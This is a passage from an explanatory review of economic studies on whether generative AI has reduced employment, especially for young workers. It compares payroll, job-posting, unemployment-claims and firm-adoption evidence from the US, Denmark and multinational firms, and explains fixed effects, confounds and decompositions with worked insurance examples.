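All these methods divide a change into parts without identifying its cause. If higher interest rates led banks to advertise fewer analyst jobs, the composition effect would be negative even if no bank used AI. Wang and colleagues addressed part of this problem by repeating their split within each broad industry, so that a slump in finance or technology as a whole could not affect the result. The estimated effect of redesign hardly changed, and the estimated shift in hiring became modestly smaller. But a slump can hit some jobs in an industry harder than others. For example, a bank that lends less might stop hiring credit analysts but keep hiring security guards.

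Chen and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because China had a property downturn and many of the steepest declines were in sales jobs. Exposure still fell when they left out property, construction, information and software. But they conclude that their results are equally consistent with an ordinary business cycle and an effect of AI.

Redesign is no easier to attribute to AI, since adopting AI could raise or lower exposure. A company whose software now drafts reports may stop listing drafting in its job advertisements, which lowers exposure. But it may also start asking people to build and run AI systems, and such work often counts as exposed. For example, the technical consultant job that scored 0.87 involved developing AI agents that search company documents, a task the model rated E2. The within-group effect could therefore be small even if AI caused a lot of redesign, or large for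 reasons unrelated to AI.

*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, comes closer to a causal test of shifts in hiring. It compares more and less exposed occupations within the same industry in Texas. A 10-percentage-point higher share of tasks that AI can automate was associated with about 8 per cent fewer job advertisements by early 2025. Firms that had existed throughout the period cut back by similar amounts, so the decline was not mainly due to new companies with small staffs. But the data give each occupation a fixed exposure score, so they cannot show whether jobs were redesigned.

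Because advertisements cover only new hiring, they can also exaggerate change in the existing workforce. If an insurer has 100 analysts and replaces ten a year, and the exposure of newly advertised jobs falls from 60 to 50, the average for all its analysts falls only to 59 after a year. Advertisements can also miss changes to existing jobs, as when Ruth's company changed her work without advertising her job. Occupations with high turnover are overrepresented, and Dodini and Smith point out that Lightcast has too few advertisements for farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. An advertisement also may not lead to a hire, and Revelio Labs reports that the number of advertisements per external hire has risen for six years.

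Finally, the wording of job advertisements can change while the work stays the same, as when employers stop listing a skill that everyone has. If recruiters start to write advertisements with chatbots, thousands of descriptions could change at once. A language model that extracts tasks from the text would record all these changes as redesign. Wang and colleagues suggest linking advertisements to records of firms and their employees, which would show whether a rewritten job led to different hiring, pay or careers. Researchers would still have to ask workers whether the work itself had changed.

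## What comparisons between exposed and unexposed workers measure

Payroll records, unlike job advertisements, show whom firms employ, but they don't show how many people those firms would employ if AI did not exist. Researchers have to estimate that by comparing workers or firms that AI affected early with others that it has hardly affected. They can do this because AI can do more of an analyst's work than a roofer's, and because some firms adopted it years before others. Each comparison leaves out any change that both groups share, which may include part of AI's own effect.

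### Different answers from the same numbers

Suppose half the insurers in a country adopt AI and the other half do not. Each half employs 1,000 analysts, whose work is exposed to AI, and 1,000 inspectors of damaged homes, whose work is not. AI cuts analyst jobs at the adopters by 4 per cent, but these firms also win customers, which adds 5 per cent to their jobs in every occupation. Their rivals lose 3 per cent of their jobs in every occupation.

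| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts at adopters | 1,000 | 1,010 | +1% |
| Inspectors at adopters | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
| Analysts at rivals | 1,000 | 970 | −3% |
| Inspectors at rivals | 1,000 | 970 | −3% |

Three researchers could report three different results:

| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts and inspectors at adopters | −4 | Did AI change the mix of jobs inside adopting firms? |
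| Analysts at adopters and at rivals | +4 | Did analyst jobs do better at firms that adopted AI? |
| All analysts, before and after | −1 | Does the industry employ fewer analysts? |

A fourth researcher might compare all analysts with all inspectors. The number of analysts has fallen by 1 per cent and the number of inspectors has risen by 1 per cent, a gap of −2 percentage points, but the industry still employs 4,000 people. A gap between exposed and unexposed workers can therefore appear without any overall loss of jobs.

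Even the −1 measures AI's effect only if the rivals shrank because of AI, for instance because their customers left for cheaper insurers. Suppose instead that the same employment figures arose during a recession that, without AI, would have cut every insurer's workforce by 3 per cent. There would then have been 1,940 analysts without AI rather than the actual 1,980, so AI would have raised their number by about 2 per cent.

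### What fixed effects remove

A fixed effect is a statistical control that removes everything common to a group, such as all workers in one firm in one month. Three kinds are common in this research:

| Fixed effect | What it removes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Firm by month | Changes shared by all of a firm's occupations, such as a lost contract | Adopters' growth and rivals' losses |
| Occupation by month | Changes shared by all firms that employ an occupation, such as a national shortage of analysts | Any effect of AI on the occupation that is the same at every firm |
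| Industry by month | Changes shared by a whole industry, such as a slump in insurance | Growth or decline of the industry because of AI |

With firm-by-month effects, which compare workers within the same firm, analysts in the example did 4 points worse than inspectors at the adopters and the same as inspectors at the rivals. With occupation-by-month effects, which compare workers in the same occupation across firms, analysts did 4 points better at adopters than at rivals, and inspectors did 8 points better. Using both kinds of effects gives 4 minus 8, or −4, which is the direct effect of AI on analysts. This estimate leaves out the adopters' growth, the rivals' losses and the change in total employment.

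Hampole and colleagues could use both because their exposure measure differed between companies. They predicted it from the universities where each company's staff had studied. Most exposure scores give an occupation the same value at every company, so an occupation-by-month effect would remove all the variation in exposure and leave nothing to estimate.

Leaving out a control can be just as misleading. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares US industries by their exposure to language models. Without controls for broad sectors, one of its estimates of employment at existing workplaces reflects trends in retail, wholesale and information relative to health care and construction, so the paper does not treat that estimate as an effect of AI.

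### The payroll study of young workers

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and follows employment by age. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 6 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older workers in those occupations had risen 6 to 9 per cent. With controls for changes at each firm, the young workers' employment had fallen 16 per cent relative to that of people their age in the least exposed occupations.

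The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. Its main figure no longer uses firm controls. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the gap does not mean that 19 per cent of the exposed jobs disappeared.

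Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent. The break at age 25 is not sharp, though. Employment of people aged 26 to 30 grew 5 to 7 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, depending on the sample. ADP Research reports that employment in this age group fell by 2.1 per cent in highly exposed jobs in the year to July 2026 and rose by 1.8 per cent in the least exposed ones.

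The gap among the youngest workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. The likelihood of leaving fell at least as much for young people in highly exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which classify each use as automating a task or augmenting the person doing it. In both versions of the study, young workers' employment fell in occupations where automating uses were most common, but not where augmenting uses were most common. In the 2026 version, occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4 points less among 26- to 30-year-olds and under 1 point less among the over-50s. Occupations with more augmentation had slightly faster employment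 growth among workers over 40, but no clear difference in growth among the youngest.

This age pattern is the study's most direct evidence that AI is responsible, since there is no obvious reason for a general slump to follow the way people use Claude. But the labels describe chats rather than employers' decisions, and employers may need fewer people even when AI only helps each of them work faster. Hardly anyone uses Claude in the occupations with the least augmentation, although the results were similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out occupations with little use.

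### Comparing workers at the same firm

Young people in exposed occupations might simply work for firms that had a bad few years. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a regression of this form:

log(expected employment) = α(firm, exposure group) + β(firm, month) + γ(exposure group, month)

α is the usual size of an exposure group at a firm, and β is the firm-by-month effect. The result of interest is γ, the extra change in an exposure group's size since November 2022, compared with the least exposed fifth. The researchers ran the regression separately for each age group, so for young workers β removes any change in how many young people a firm employs across all its occupations. If AI led a firm to stop hiring young people for every kind of job, γ would not show it.

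The results for ages 22 to 25, converted from logs to percentages, have changed between versions:

| Data and firms included | Most exposed fifth | Next most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, larger employers only | −11.0% | −10.0% |
| Data to June 2026, same restriction | −5.2% | −12.0% |
| Data to June 2026, most firms | −6.6% | −10.7% |

The −5.2 per cent estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It halved partly because the researchers improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes, which affected roughly 30 per cent of the sample. A change that large makes the estimate a weak basis for a headline. The most exposed occupations also did better than the next group, which is odd because the effect should be largest where exposure is highest.

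Without firm controls, the gaps are much larger, at about 19 and 16 points, probably because exposed young workers were concentrated at firms that cut back on young staff in general. The insurance example can produce the same pattern. Suppose the rivals employ 1,500 of the 2,000 analysts and the adopters employ 1,500 of the 2,000 inspectors. With the same percentage changes as before, total analyst employment falls by 2 per cent and total inspector employment rises by 3 per cent. The overall gap is now −5 points, though the gap inside any one firm is no wider than −4.

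Which figure is better depends on why some firms shrank. If higher interest rates hurt them, the firm controls rightly remove that effect. If they lost customers to competitors that used AI, the controls remove part of the effect we want to measure.

### Results that measure different things

Some findings cited against the payroll study are compatible with it. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that measures of exposure, automation or augmentation were related to changes in employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by co-authors of that work, reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT appeared.

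Those results cover workers of all ages. In the ADP sample, fewer than a tenth of workers are aged 22 to 25. If they made up a tenth of an exposed occupation and their number were 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, total employment in the occupation would be only about 2 per cent lower, a difference a survey could easily miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread displacement. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample.

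Unemployment is also a separate measure. A Brookings research review contrasts the payroll study with work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations. Unemployment can stay low while young people's employment falls if graduates take other jobs or stay in education.

Headcounts and employment rates also measure different things. An employment rate is the share of a population that is in work, so it can fall while headcount rises. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults at every level of education than for other workers. Those rates don't show which occupations young people failed to enter.

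### When the decline began, and why

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that job advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who are economists at Google, argue that employment fell later than advertisements did because firms stopped replacing people who left.

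They also think AI could not have reduced young workers' employment so fast. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies. Firms across the country are unlikely to have reorganised their work around a chatbot within six or seven months of its release.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk of unemployment in exposed groups rose from early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Exposure after the release had no significant effect of its own when the researchers let exposed groups respond differently to interest rates, although the effect looked large without that adjustment.

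Frank and colleagues measured proportional changes, which may partly explain why their result seems to contradict Eckhardt and Goldschlag's. If unemployment rises from 2 to 3 per cent in exposed jobs and from 5 to 6.5 per cent in others, exposed workers have the smaller rise in percentage points but the larger proportional rise.

Unemployment insurance claims also count people who have lost a job, whereas the payroll gap comes mainly from people whom firms never hired. Many new graduates cannot claim, so Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to study them. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the decline again began before ChatGPT. This finding challenges the payroll study more seriously than the claims data do, because it covers the same group of people as the payroll study.

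Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted part of the criticism in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. With firm-by-month effects, the decline in the most exposed jobs became significant only in 2024, and they wrote that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. A decline starting in 2024 fits the spread of AI at work much better than one starting in late 2022. But the 2024 date comes from estimates made before the August 2026 corrections, which made the effect smaller and less certain.

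The two sides therefore agree that something other than AI hurt exposed jobs in 2022, but they disagree about whether interest rates can explain what followed. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates by Zens and co-authors of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 points.

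That control is limited because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, it relies on estimates by Zens and co-authors that come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. The estimates may therefore be a poor guide to how office jobs responded in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work to support the opposite point, that interest rate changes disproportionately affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate.

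Later data make it less likely that interest rates are the whole explanation. Relative to the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points during the pandemic, then fell about 30 points from mid-2020 to mid-2026. They were back to their 2018 and 2019 position by around November 2022, then fell about 17 points below it. The gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall. A delayed effect of high rates or a lasting change in how firms hire could still explain the decline, but a simple correction after the pandemic boom is unlikely.

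### Are older workers a fair comparison?

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the absence of a similar gap among older workers is not strong evidence against a general slump in exposed occupations. They imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which all hiring stops for a year and nobody loses a job. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, ages 22 to 25, and no new 22-year-olds replace those who turn 23. That group loses a quarter of its members, while the older groups stay level because younger colleagues age into them.

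A hiring freeze that applies equally to everyone can therefore look like a loss of entry-level jobs. In line with this, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite a similar result from 110 economies, where advertisements fell more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release but not significantly more for junior jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) notes that new entrants are often the first affected when hiring slows.

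Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than ageing alone would explain. They find a similar gap between exposed and unexposed workers among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. People enter those jobs at similar ages whether or not the work is exposed, so a hiring freeze should produce little gap there.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They measured how the gap between exposed and other jobs changed among young workers, then subtracted the change among older workers:

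R = [log(young, exposed) − log(young, other)] − [log(older, exposed) − log(older, other)]

Each term is the log of employment in that group. This comparison cancels anything that affects young and older workers in exposed jobs equally, including any equal effect of AI. Government data on industries in 21 states, from 2022 to the end of 2025, give these changes in log points, which are close to percentages when small:

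| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
| Ages 35–44 | +2.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |

R therefore fell by 17.8. It fell by similar amounts, 16.8 and 19.3, after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. An ordinary downturn can evidently produce such a gap. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs after those recessions, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up.

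In Meng and Chen's other source, the government's monthly household survey, the fall is 12.7 when they compare national totals, which show what happened to most workers. It is only 2.0 when they count each combination of occupation, state and month equally, which shows what happened in the typical combination, however few people it contains.

### Education and remote work

Exposed occupations also employ more graduates and allow more work from home. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 points to 9. In their other sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

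The smaller figures are better if something else has harmed young graduates' prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The larger ones are better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, because the control would then remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably treat the two as a range, but this leaves the size of the gap uncertain by a factor of two or three.

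The dispute over remote work is more clearly about facts. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. They argue that it is too early to blame AI for the fall in early-career hiring, because the jobs exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. They found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens a great deal when they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied this method as closely as they could with ADP data, the link with AI grew stronger, and remote work did not explain the fall.

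One team defined junior hires by job seniority and the other by age, so they may partly have measured different things. Applying both definitions to the same workers would show how much the choice of definition matters.

### Errors in exposure scores

All these comparisons depend on which occupations count as exposed. Suppose two equally large groups of occupations, one truly exposed and one not, and employment falls by 10 per cent in the first and stays the same in the second. If an exposure score misclassifies a fifth of each group, employment appears to fall by 8 per cent in the "exposed" group and 2 per cent in the "unexposed" group, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10. Random errors like these make the effect look smaller than it is. Errors that systematically favour a particular type of job can make it look either too small or too large.

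Scores based on AI companies' records have a further problem: chatbot users are not representative of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares eleven exposure measures across 22 broad groups of occupations. In one test, higher exposure was associated with slower job growth in official projections, but adjusting the score to match the workforce reduced the association by almost half, from −0.70 to −0.38 per standard deviation.

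Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure scores and each time found a fall of 10 to 13 per cent in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth, so the result doesn't depend on one score. But scores that all rate office work as highly exposed would also show a similar fall if remote work or a slump in office hiring had caused it, so these results do little to identify the cause.

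### Jobs outside the payroll sample

ADP's data may also not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2.2 points less in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows much faster growth in exposed jobs than in others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of the discrepancy between the sources.

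The ADP sample contains few very small firms, and the main results cover only firms that stayed in the data throughout. If young analysts moved from large insurers to start-ups, the sample would show the loss of their old jobs but not their new ones. Similarly, someone who saw only the rivals in the insurance example would count 30 lost analyst jobs and miss the ten that the adopters added. ADP also keeps its clients anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check which firms had adopted AI.

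## Firms that adopt AI compared with firms that do not

Two insurers with the same mix of analysts and adjusters get the same exposure score, even if one has bought a drafting system and the other has banned chatbots. Researchers can compare the two if they have a record of which firms adopted AI, which the payroll study lacked. They can also check whether exposed jobs are disappearing faster at firms that use AI. If those jobs are disappearing just as fast at firms that don't, that would suggest another cause.

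Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in the same months, and found in *Firm Data on AI* that 69 per cent of firms used it. They note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because samples and question wording differ. A firm that counts as an adopter in one study may therefore be in the comparison group in another.

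### Adopters were different to begin with

Firms that choose to adopt AI are not typical. *Who Adopts AI?* (2026), a study of Danish firms, links adoption mainly to a firm's size, its digital infrastructure and the education of its workforce. Among the US customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, a firm's funding source predicts adoption better than its sector does, according to Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*. Firms with venture capital are especially likely to use AI, but investors pick such firms because they expect them to grow. A simple comparison with older firms would therefore count growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of AI. Comparisons can also understate AI's effect on growth, for example if a firm that is losing customers buys AI to cut costs.

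*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of a study of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, compares the pay of chatbot users with that of similar people who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged it. Users earned about 9 per cent more if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4 per cent more if they did not. These differences existed in full before ChatGPT was released, so a researcher with data from 2024 alone could have mistaken them for an effect of using chatbots.

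Controlling for firms' characteristics may not make firms that adopt AI comparable with firms that do not. Among firms that employ the same occupation, the characteristics in the Danish data explain only 1.3 per cent of the variation in whether a firm encourages chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that many otherwise similar firms chose differently, which makes them easier to compare. But most of the reasons for the choice are not in the data, so nobody can check whether those reasons also affected hiring.

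### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, deals with these differences by comparing each firm with its own past. Statistics Denmark has surveyed firms about AI every year since 2022, even though the EU's statistical office dropped its AI questions that year. The researchers could therefore identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They linked the survey to a monthly register of every wage payment in the country.

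They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its employment later deviated from that trend. They then compared AI adopters with firms in the same narrowly defined industry that reported no AI use.

A firm that adopts AI can fall behind comparable firms in employment growth without dismissing anyone. Suppose a small insurer that adopted AI had 40 employees in January 2023 and had been growing by 5 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have 44.1 employees two years later. If it has 42, it has grown but is 4.8 per cent below its trend. If comparable firms without AI are 1 per cent above their trends, the gap is nearly 6 per cent.

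The Danish results, relative to firms without AI, were:

| Group | Employment relative to its earlier path |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | −6% |
| All adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, late 2025 | about −15% |
| Larger adopters | no clear change |
| Exposed occupations at adopters | −25% |
| Other occupations at adopters | −7% |

The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time workers as one full-time worker. Larger adopters moved employment from exposed occupations to others, but their total headcount stayed on trend.

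The smaller firms hired less, and departures did not rise. Across all adopters, the number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 per cent below its expected path, and the average age of the workforce rose. The fall was sharpest among young, university-educated workers. Among small firms, adopters around the middle of the growth range grew significantly less than comparable non-adopters, while the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters. The slower growth among small adopters was therefore not due to a few collapsing firms.

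Wages did not respond. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler's *Prompting Change* (2026), slides on an earlier version of the study, explains that the comparison could miss an effect on wages because firms in one industry hire from the same pool of workers. If AI lowered the market wage for analysts, adopters and non-adopters would both pay less, and a comparison between them would find no difference.

The result depended on monthly data. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the kind of data most adoption studies use, the plausible range ran from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent. Studies that find no effect in annual data may be too imprecise to detect one.

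### Other explanations for the Danish gap

Bonin and colleagues do not claim a causal effect, because firms probably decide on AI and employment together as part of a wider strategy. A manager who wants to keep costs down might freeze hiring and buy a chatbot in the same month. Employment at the firm would then fall below its expected path even if the chatbot were useless. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, which is consistent with this explanation but also with firms still learning to use AI.

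The 7 per cent fall in less exposed occupations is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If AI had only replaced people in exposed work, employment in other occupations should have stayed on its path, or risen above it if lower costs brought in more customers. In a firm on course for 50 employees, 11 of them in exposed occupations, a 25 per cent shortfall among the 11 and a 7 per cent shortfall among the other 39 would each mean about three fewer people. The combined shortfall would be 11 per cent, and half of the missing jobs would be in work that AI should hardly affect. They might be support jobs that depended on the exposed ones, or AI might affect these occupations more than their exposure scores suggest. But weaker sales or a general hiring freeze would produce the same pattern.

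The choice of path matters as well. If adopters had grown 4 percentage points a year faster than similar firms in 2021 and 2022, when exposed jobs were booming, and both groups had then grown at the same rate, adopters would be about 11 per cent below their old path relative to the others by late 2025, even without any effect of AI. Both groups followed their paths almost identically before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because the researchers fitted the paths to 2021 and 2022.

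The earlier version is somewhat more reassuring. Its employment data begin in 2018 and show a fall of about 8 per cent over two years. When Bonin and colleagues gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters in size, wages and hours before 2023, the fall grew to about 14 per cent, so differences in those characteristics do not explain it. The pattern was similar when they weighted firms by employment, which is a little surprising if employment at large adopters stayed on its earlier trend.

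A slowdown after the pandemic would probably have affected large adopters too, and the lower hiring was concentrated in exposed occupations, as one would expect if AI were a cause. A slowdown alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern very well. The safest reading is that small firms that adopted AI early also hired less, especially for work that AI can do, and that AI probably accounts for some of the difference.

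In the study's exact decomposition, about a quarter of the employment decline linked to industry exposure comes from adopters shrinking more than other firms in their industry. If employment in an exposed industry fell 4 per cent further than elsewhere, adoption would account for about 1 percentage point. The other 3 points would arise because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. A study that used only industry exposure scores might attribute all 4 points to AI.

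### Foreign affiliates in 41 countries

Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that do not can mislead, because firms choose when to adopt. To address this problem, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied multinational companies, using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if its advertisements included work with generative AI. They then compared the foreign affiliates of adopters with similar affiliates of other companies over time.

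This helps because an affiliate in Brazil may get AI because its parent company elsewhere decided to use it, not because managers in Brazil want fewer junior staff. The design still assumes the parent does not change its affiliates in other ways at the same time. A company that adopts AI might also reorganise its offices worldwide, for instance by moving senior work abroad.

Junior workers' share of employment fell at the affiliates of adopters, mainly because senior employment grew. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment rose 6.7 per cent, junior employment fell 3 per cent and the junior share fell 1.9 percentage points. The data run from January 2021 to March 2026.

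An invented affiliate with 30 junior and 70 senior workers shows how these figures fit together:

| | Junior workers | Senior workers | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 30.0% |
| Only junior employment changes | 29.1 | 70 | 29.4% |
| Only senior employment changes | 30 | 74.7 | 28.7% |
| Both change | 29.1 | 74.7 | 28.0% |

Growth in senior employment alone accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in the junior share. Total employment rises by almost 4 per cent, from 100 to 103.8, though someone who saw only a headline about the falling junior share could easily think the affiliate had cut jobs.

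Chandar and Klein Teeselink also use a model to split the change in demand for each group of workers into two parts. Put simply:

Change in demand for a group = firm-wide productivity effect + change in the group's task content

The productivity effect, which arises when the firm sells more, is the same for all workers. Task content, the share of the firm's work that a particular group does, can rise for senior workers while it falls for junior ones.

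If the productivity effect were 2 per cent, a 3 per cent fall in junior employment would mean that changes in task content had reduced demand for juniors by about 5 per cent. The 6.7 per cent rise among seniors would include a task-content gain of about 4.7 per cent. With no productivity effect, the task-content effects would be −3 per cent for juniors and +6.7 per cent for seniors. The difference between the two groups is 9.7 points in both cases, so the evidence that work shifted towards seniors does not depend on the size of the productivity effect. That size does matter for total employment, where the evidence is weaker. Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe the productivity gains and the overall growth in employment as modest, and the evidence for them as suggestive.

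Senior employment also shifted towards exposed occupations. Junior employment appears to have shifted away from them, though the estimates are less clear. An occupation's exposure score does not capture this difference, because a junior analyst whose drafts AI now writes has the same score as the senior analyst who checks them.

Job advertisements are an imperfect record of AI adoption. A company may give all its staff a chatbot without ever mentioning it in an advertisement, and one that advertises for AI skills may be planning to expand. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements capture the use of general tools such as chatbots well, and asked workers instead.

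### Danish workers and their workplaces

Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 7,000 workplaces. About 43 per cent of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, and only 6 per cent prohibited it. Use depended heavily on what the employer did, though many workers used chatbots without any support:

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
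| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

About 8 per cent of chatbot users whose employers did nothing had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with 17 or 18 per cent where employers were active. About 42 per cent of the new tasks involved producing content, 35 per cent involved checking AI's output or handling ethics and compliance, and 26 per cent involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work, mostly in dealing with students' use of AI.

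Among users, 85 per cent said they put saved time into other tasks, about 30 per cent said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks. The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could do more than one of these things.

None of this had a visible effect on pay or hours by December 2024. After allowing for earlier trends, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. Daily users and people who said they saved over an hour a day did no better or worse than others. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) had earlier put the limit at 1 per cent. With the wider limit, shorter hours could account for up to two-thirds of the time saved, rather than one-third.

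Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024 their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4 per cent of a full-time job relative to non-users. Chatbots may help people enter a new line of work, or people who have just changed jobs may find chatbots especially useful. Earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but people often change occupation for better pay, so a comparison with non-users who also switched would be more informative.

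Total hours did not change at workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots, and the researchers could again rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Early-career workers' share of employment did not change at these workplaces either, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than a third of a percentage point. Across Denmark, that share had fallen by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8 per cent. If the share had fallen by the most the estimates allow at all of the 43 per cent of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, they would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

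This is strong evidence that the early decline in young workers' jobs was not concentrated at firms that adopted chatbots. It does not rule out every effect of AI. Firms might stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI later, and if adopters and non-adopters both did so, comparing them would not reveal it. Adopters might also hire people away from other firms, which would make adoption look better for employment than it was. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that adopters can hardly have affected other firms much, because the adopters' own employment did not change. This is a good response to the concern about hiring from other firms, but it does not address the possibility that firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI.

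### What executives report

More than 90 per cent of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent said the same of sales per employee. These figures include executives at firms that do not use AI. If none of those executives reported an effect, the share reporting one at firms that use AI could be as high as about 14 per cent.

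Executives know their firm's plans better than any outside researcher, but their answers depend on a guess about what would have happened without AI. A firm of 50 people whose headcount is 11 per cent below its earlier path has hired five or six fewer people than it would have on that path. Its chief executive may remember hiring few people that year but not connect this with AI.

They expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up by 1.4 per cent, output up by 0.8 per cent and employment down by 0.7 per cent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. This implies that they expected AI to save more labour than the growth in demand would require. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. All these figures are forecasts rather than measured effects.

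### Why the results differ

The four studies define adoption differently and compare adopters with different groups:

| Study | Adopters | Comparison | Data end | Main employment result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
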